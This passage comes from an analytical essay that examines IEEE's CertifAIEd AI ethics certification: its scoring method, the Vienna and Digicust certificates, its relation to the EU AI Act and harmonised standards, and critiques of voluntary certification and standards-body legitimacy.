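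The client then collects evidence, which can include screenshots, design documents, organization charts, minutes of meetings and system logs. The assessor comments on it and helps the client understand what each requirement asks for. By default each goal receives a score from 1 to 5:

- 5: excels baseline requirements
- 4: sustains baseline requirements
- 3: meets baseline requirements (the usual pass mark)
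- 2: needs improvement
- 1: does not meet requirements

Especially risky elements may need a score above 3, and assessors can use another scale where it suits the evidence. In the bias suite, for example, the goal of fitting a system to its setting is scored from 0 to 2. The assessor also reports either "no critical findings" in the detailed mandatory requirements or "areas requiring attention for improvement".

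Finally, the client writes up the results in a document called a Case for Ethics. An independent certifier reviews it, reports on each criterion and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public register. IEEE also lets lead assessors license a different logo, "Assessed with CertifAIEd AI Ethics", for assessments they perform themselves. A buyer could easily confuse this logo with the certifier's mark.

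### Example: a chatbot without an opt-out

Suppose an energy company's chatbot answers questions about bills, decides on small refunds, and writes so fluently that customers could mistake it for a person. The transparency goal "awareness of AIS interaction" covers this case and has three mandatory requirements, all of which apply at low impact. The findings and scores below are invented.

| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Score |
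|---|---|---|
| Users know they are dealing with an AI | A clear notice before the chat begins | 5 |
| Users can opt out | No way to reach a human being | 1 |
| Users can challenge a decision | A form that staff answer within two days | 4 |

The plain average is (5 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 3.3, which is above the pass mark, so the company passes even though a customer whose problem the chatbot can't understand has nowhere else to go. Weights could make this worse. If awareness counted for half and the other two scores for a quarter each, the result would rise to 3.75. If the lowest score determined the result, it would be 1 and the company would fail.

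IEEE doesn't publish which of these rules assessors use. It bases the overall score on an "aggregate of satisfying sublevel goals" but gives no formula, and the calculation was also unspecified in WeFA.

The check for critical findings should catch the missing opt-out, because the requirement is mandatory and the chatbot fails it. But catching it may not stop the certificate. IEEE labels the two possible findings for the governance goal in the bias suite "pass" and "fail". The transparency suite has no such labels, and a company could read "areas requiring attention for improvement" as mere advice. The published criteria also don't define what makes a finding critical. A sensible certifier would presumably refuse the certificate, but it would be better to have a written rule that a score below the pass mark on any mandatory requirement means failure, whatever the average.

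### How much the scores can bear

Each specification carries the notice "this document is NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". Unlike IEEE 7000, the CertifAIEd criteria never went to a formal vote. Only members of the programme reviewed them, and the privacy group lists five people. This limited review left errors in the drafting. The first goal in the transparency suite introduces its requirements as "privacy" requirements. Another transparency requirement reads, in full, "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", although the required evidence is the *absence* of such cases. Their absence is weak evidence of transparency anyway, because people can't sue over something they never found out about.

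A bigger problem is that IEEE has published only the top level of each suite, while the overall score depends on the levels below. Clients see the criteria that apply to them, and assessors presumably learn the rest on the training course, which costs $1,995 according to IEEE's *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?*. Customers and journalists can't redo the calculation to find out why a product received a 4. This is awkward because IEEE uses the same scheme to tell companies to put transparency ahead of intellectual property.

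The scores also depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. The published criteria don't explain where "sustains" ends and "excels" begins, and they require only that a notice to users be "reasonable and proportionate". It would be easy to test how much this matters by having several assessors score the same evidence, but no figures from such a test seem to be public. Without them, the difference between a 3 and a 4 could reflect the choice of assessor as much as the product, and at the pass mark that difference decides whether the product passes.

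IEEE's main safeguard is vetting the assessors. Candidates must pass an exam and submit a "Case for Competence", which a panel scores before interviewing them. The certifier then reviews each product as a second opinion. These steps protect against careless or incompetent assessors, but two competent assessors can still disagree about what is proportionate.

IEEE acknowledges in all four specifications that certification can't cover every eventuality and will fall behind current practice unless someone keeps the criteria up to date. It deliberately leaves out specifics to give organizations flexibility in how they meet the requirements. Hessami argues that independent scrutiny by competent people demonstrates a "verified Duty of Care" and reveals a product's strengths and shortfalls.

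Hessami is right that having an outsider ask to see the opt-out button is much better than having nobody ask. But he also calls certification a basis for public trust, and IEEE goes further in its leaflet, telling companies that a certificate will "project an image of responsibility" and indicate to people that the product supports their autonomy and freedoms. Outsiders can't reproduce the score, and nobody seems to have measured how consistent the assessors are, so the score is weak support for these claims.

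### Scores compared with an ethics assurance case

Porter and colleagues instead begin their ethics assurance case with one claim, that using a particular system for its intended purpose in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The rest of the document must support the claim with arguments based on evidence.

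The argument first covers who benefits from the system, who bears the remaining risk of harm, and whose autonomy the system restricts, and then whether the distribution of all three is fair to each group. Porter and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robo-taxi service in a city centre. Passengers might gain mobility, residents might get cleaner air, and the operator would mostly gain money. They warn against treating the pattern as a checklist and acknowledge that it sets a higher bar than much proposed regulation.

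In the chatbot example, the energy company would have to explain why customers who can't get help from the chatbot could not reasonably object to losing access to staff. It could not justify that loss to them by pointing to its excellent notice, even though the notice scores a 5.

CertifAIEd also ends in a kind of argument. IEEE describes the Case for Ethics as presenting a claim that the system and its use are ethically sound, with evidence for each criterion. The published material lacks the reasoning that leads from "the product meets each criterion" to "the product is ethically sound". That reasoning matters most when criteria conflict. A lender may need to record applicants' ethnicity to check for bias, which could conflict with the privacy suite's warning against combining personal data in ways people don't expect. Porter and colleagues include such trade-offs in the argument. A Case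 for Ethics that only listed the criteria a product had met would treat compliance as enough, a mistake Hessami had criticised in safety assessors.

The assurance case also has weaknesses. Porter and colleagues illustrated it only with the imaginary taxis, and they don't describe how to carry out the analysis at each stage. Deciding what people could "reasonably reject" takes at least as much judgement as deciding between a 3 and a 4. A buyer comparing ten products will also find scores much easier to use than long arguments. But a reader who disagrees with an argument can point to the step she thinks is wrong, whereas to challenge a CertifAIEd score she would first need to see the unpublished criteria.

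## Certificates and voluntary standards as governance: Vienna, the EU AI Act and the critics

The first product to earn a CertifAIEd certificate was a program that sorts emails. IEEE announced the certificate in 2021 as one for the City of Vienna, and still used Vienna as its notable example in June 2026.

### Vienna's email sorter

Wien Energie, an energy supplier in Vienna's Wiener Stadtwerke group, receives more than a thousand customer emails a day. Sorting them by hand into about 15 categories took up one employee's working day. In 2019 the group began developing a machine learning system to sort them, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. A person still reads and answers every email.

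*The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, an IEEE Standards Association article by the group's data scientist, Dietmar Schabus, gives the fullest account of the assessment. The company explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts, who rated it against the programme's 26 values. The panel judged the system low risk and chose accountability as the most relevant suite. The company then compiled a 150-page Case for Ethics with evidence on 43 criteria, from error analysis to "human authority and autonomy". The panel commented on each criterion, and IEEE confirmed that the case justified a certificate.

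Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022) add, in their slides *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* for an Austrian government event, that IEEE led the risk rating and the choice of suite. The company therefore had less room to negotiate its impact level than clients have under IEEE's current leaflet.

IEEE SA announced the certification on 15 November 2021 in *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark*. It called Vienna the first city in the world to earn the mark but did not name the software or the suite, so a reader could easily conclude that IEEE had examined the city's use of AI in general.

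The announcement also quotes Peter Weinelt, a deputy director general, who says that data security and data protection must come first and that this is why they had the system certified. But the panel had chosen only the accountability suite, so the privacy suite was never applied to a system that had learned from several hundred thousand customer emails, though data protection law still covered it. Wiener Stadtwerke also tells the public that the certification programme's purpose is to ensure "transparency, privacy and more". That describes the programme accurately but is misleading about this certificate.

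It is hard to tell what the assessment changed. Schabus says the experts gave "many useful pointers", but he doesn't name one that the company acted on. Neither the Case for Ethics nor the assessment report seems to be public. In a comment on his article, a reader considering the framework asked for the full report and the lists of values and criteria. The published accountability specification wouldn't have helped much with a low-risk system. Most of the 43 criteria presumably come from the unpublished levels or an earlier version.

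The City of Vienna was also a founding member of the programme, and Schabus had already called the first results "very promising" in a 2020 announcement carried by I-Connect007. Such support from a participant is normal in a proof of concept, which is what IEEE calls the pilot, but it makes the case weaker as evidence.

The case shows that a company can complete the process and that participants thought it worthwhile, but not that certification made the sorter better, because there is no uncertified sorter to compare it with. The company chose a low-risk system with a human reader behind it, and the same staff with the same data might have done as well without IEEE. A proper test would take a dozen utilities with similar software, certify half at random, and count a year later how often each sends an urgent email to the wrong team. Even counting Wien Energie's misdirected urgent emails before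 and after the assessment would help.

### Two known products and several hundred people

The other certificate on public record belongs to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, assessed it over about a year, finishing in summer 2024, and considered accountability, privacy, bias and transparency. This was a harder test than Vienna's, since the assessor came from outside IEEE and looked at more than one property. But TÜV SÜD's announcement again does not report any findings or changes to the product.

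The certificate, IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification*, is for version 06.2024 of the software. Digicust has presumably updated its product since then, so customers in December 2026 may be using a version the assessor did not examine. IEEE also states on the certificate that it gives no warranty and "assumes no liability of any kind".

Public announcements cover only these two certified products, but there may be more. IEEE SA's product page for the programme, *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, links to a registry but gives no total.

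IEEE has had much more success in certifying people. It had 167 authorized assessors in 28 countries in November 2024, and the registry in IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* listed about 305 in July 2026. A second registry, in IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification*, listed about 240 certified professionals in November 2026. Many people, including Hessami, are on both lists, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Certified professionals need a year's experience of using AI at work and must pass an exam. A non-member who studies alone pays $1,448 in total.

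There are roughly 150 assessors for each product known to hold a certificate. In May 2024 IEEE SA said the programme was still ramping up and that IEEE was building a pool of assessors to meet future demand. Two and a half years later there is little public sign of that demand. The training may still do some good, since an assessor employed by a company can object to a bad design even when no certificate is involved, but nobody seems to have measured this.

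Austrian Standards, the national standards body, uses the international edition of IEEE 7000 as a basis for certifying people who support AI projects, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*.

### What counts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality and arrange for human oversight, among other things. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards.

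A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove by other means that it complies.

A standard acquires this status in stages. The European Commission formally requests standards from the European standards organizations, and for the AI Act a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the drafts. Hessami sits on railway committees at CENELEC, whose counterpart for most other industries is CEN. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity depends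 on that reference, as the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, also notes.

IEEE 7000 does not have this status. Its adoption by ISO and IEC makes it an international standard, but CEN and CENELEC would still have to adopt it for this purpose and the Commission would have to approve it. A CertifAIEd certificate is even further from this status, because the criteria behind it are not a standard. IEEE has advertised the programme as "compatible with upcoming regulations such as the EU AI Act". This could well be true, since a company could reuse much of its evidence, but such compatibility has no legal effect.

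A certificate can also lose its relevance when a product's use changes. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company that repurposes someone else's AI for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties under the Act. If a retailer bought a certified email sorter and used it to rank job applications, the authorities would learn almost nothing about the new use from the certificate.

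### The Commission's scientists on IEEE's documents

The most careful outside reading of IEEE's work comes from the Joint Research Centre. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared the proposed AI Act with eight IEEE documents, including IEEE 7000 and some of the CertifAIEd suites. IEEE supplied the documents, many of which were still drafts.

They found IEEE 7000 useful for the Act's risk management requirements. They praised it for being more prescriptive than the other international standards they reviewed, and for leading to product requirements that an engineer can trace back to a value. But they concluded that it can't satisfy the risk management article on its own. It would need concrete technical guidance and more thorough coverage of development, operation and monitoring after sale. It would also have to be tailored to the risks and European values behind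 the Act, with checks that give those values priority.

The last of these conditions would change the standard most. IEEE 7000 lets each company rank the values itself, within legal limits. But if legislators have already decided, for example, that job applicants need protection from discrimination, they have no reason to let a software company reopen the question.

Soler Garrido and colleagues were at least as interested in two other IEEE drafts. They recommended P7003, on algorithmic bias, partly because ISO and IEC were well behind on that subject. They found useful material on human oversight and record-keeping in P7001, on transparency, although its highest levels required explanations that might be hard to achieve in practice. Encouragingly for Hessami's assessment process, they thought the CertifAIEd criteria could in future, if not yet, provide a basis for checking compliance with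 the Act.

### The Joint Specification

IEEE has since tried to bring its criteria closer to European policy. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024) presents a specification that merges CertifAIEd with frameworks from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, and the French association Positive AI. The French research institute IRT SystemX also took part. The specification grades a system on six principles instead of giving a single pass or fail, and the partners want to build an "AI Trust" label on it. They passed it to an IEEE working group, P8000, to become a standard. MISSION KI, a German national initiative, has used it in developing its own quality standards.

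Separate grades would be an improvement because a customer could see that a product did well on privacy and badly on fairness, which an average hides. The choice of principles is odd, though, because it leaves out accountability, the only suite IEEE applied in Vienna. The six principles closely match the other six of the seven requirements that an EU expert group set out in 2019. The partners may have spread accountability across the six. The specification also doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

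### Late standards and later deadlines

Europe's own standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A month later the Commission was still pressing the committee for "long-overdue standards", according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The Commission expects the first standards to appear in 2026 and will begin its own review only afterwards, so a standard published this December would not immediately bring a presumption of conformity.

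In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that gives companies more time to comply with the AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that high-risk systems in eight listed areas now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before. The remaining high-risk deadline is August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the EU has only gained time.

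The delay is an opportunity for voluntary schemes. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so a company selling recruitment software in Europe can't yet point to compliance with them. Until then, a certificate is one of the few things it could show a worried customer.

But the law now requires some of what CertifAIEd assesses. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required companies to disclose when people are dealing with an AI. Under European law, ordinary chatbots are now expected to show a clear notice at the start of a chat, a practice that could earn a high score under the transparency suite.

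### The case for a voluntary certificate

IEEE promotes CertifAIEd mainly as a commercial advantage. It tells companies that the certificate will set their product apart and help to sell it, and that small firms lack the ethics expertise that large ones can afford. The familiar economic argument behind this is that buyers can't see how carefully a company checked its software for bias, so careful and careless companies look alike, and the careless one is probably cheaper. If an independent assessor certifies the careful company, buyers can choose it, and its competitors have to improve or lose business.

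Hessami puts more weight on the "verified Duty of Care" that he thinks independent scrutiny demonstrates. As with safety assessors, he doesn't regard compliance with the rules as enough. On this view, the law sets a minimum and a certificate recognizes companies that do more. TÜV SÜD similarly says that Digicust's certification "goes beyond the requirements imposed by law".

This argument has some merit. The Act would probably not treat Wien Energie's email sorter as high risk, so without the pilot no outsider would have asked how the company handles its errors. Even for high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets most providers check their own conformity, so an outside assessor would add an independent check there too.

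### Where the market argument breaks down

The argument starts from what buyers can't see, but the buyer is often not the person at risk. If an employer buys biased recruitment software, the applicants suffer. The employer might pay more for a certified product out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit, but it might prefer whichever product fills vacancies fastest. The people who wrote to Wien Energie didn't choose its email sorter and may not have known it existed.

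Buyers also have to understand the mark. Vienna's announcement was vague enough to mislead a careful reader. The weaker "Assessed with CertifAIEd" logo adds to the confusion, although IEEE's website says that these assessments don't meet the requirements for full certification. IEEE could easily prevent much of this confusion by printing the product version, the suites and the impact level next to the mark.

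Under IEEE's business model, companies pay the firms that assess them. These partner firms license the criteria and set their own prices, and one that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient firm. For the weaker logo, the assessed company pays $499 a year to be listed in the registry, and it can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE says a partner offering both training and assessment should keep the two separate. TÜV SÜD advertises training, assessment and certification together, though it may well assign them to different people.

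Defenders can reply that companies also pay their financial auditors, and that an inspection firm founded in 1866 has a reputation to lose. This reply is reasonable where failures come to light, as when a boiler explodes and the public learns who inspected it. But an applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that anything went wrong. IEEE also refuses liability, which removes one of the usual penalties for a bad certificate, although it tells companies that certification will reduce their own liability. It would help if IEEE published how many products have failed.

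The most serious problem is that companies with the worst systems can stay out. A voluntary scheme can cope with this if certificates are common, because buyers then wonder why a product lacks one. Only two certificates are known, so buyers can infer nothing from the lack of one. Careless companies therefore lose nothing by staying out, and even careful ones gain little by joining. Governments could change this by requiring a certificate from their suppliers. A city like Vienna buys enough software for such a requirement to have an effect, but certification would then no longer be voluntary for companies that wanted the city's business.

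*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* names the IEEE 7000 series among several instruments that often lack "enforceable, end-to-end operational controls". It proposes automatic gates, so far untested, that would block a release whenever a measurement fails to meet its threshold. The same criticism covers the EU AI Act, so making a standard compulsory would not be enough to answer it.

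### Who gave standards bodies the right to decide?

People who write AI standards have to decide how much bias is too much, or when a company may keep its methods secret. These are value judgments, and voters can't remove the people who make them.

Critics have mostly aimed this objection at the AI Act's harmonised standards rather than at IEEE. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees and warns that standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company, so he is unlikely to oppose testing itself. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the European committee also warned that the faster procedure could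 undermine consensus.

Much of this could also apply to IEEE, since volunteers wrote the CertifAIEd criteria in a programme that companies helped to found. This doesn't show that the companies shaped the criteria in their favour, but no outside body could have stopped them from doing so.

IEEE's defenders can argue that nobody has to use CertifAIEd, a defence that is not available for harmonised standards. A group of engineers may publish its opinion of what makes a good chatbot, and anyone who disagrees can ignore it. But this defence works only while the criteria have little influence. If a city required its suppliers to hold the certificate, or P8000 were incorporated into European law, the engineers' opinion would bind people who had no say in it.

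IEEE can also point out that it leaves many of the hardest choices open, such as how much bias is unacceptable. But the company under assessment then makes those choices, and it has even less of a mandate than the volunteers.

A better answer is to widen participation. The European Trade Union Confederation publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help more groups take part in the European standards work, and its representatives attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen. Participation still takes time and expertise, which a large software company can spare more easily than a patients' association.

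The strongest reply is that standards can be subject to political control, and the European standards are subject to more of it than IEEE's. Elected legislators wrote the AI Act's requirements, and the Commission has to check each harmonised standard against them before the standard gains legal force. That check may be too lenient, and the Commission answers to voters only indirectly. But no public authority has to approve the CertifAIEd criteria before IEEE certifies a product against them.
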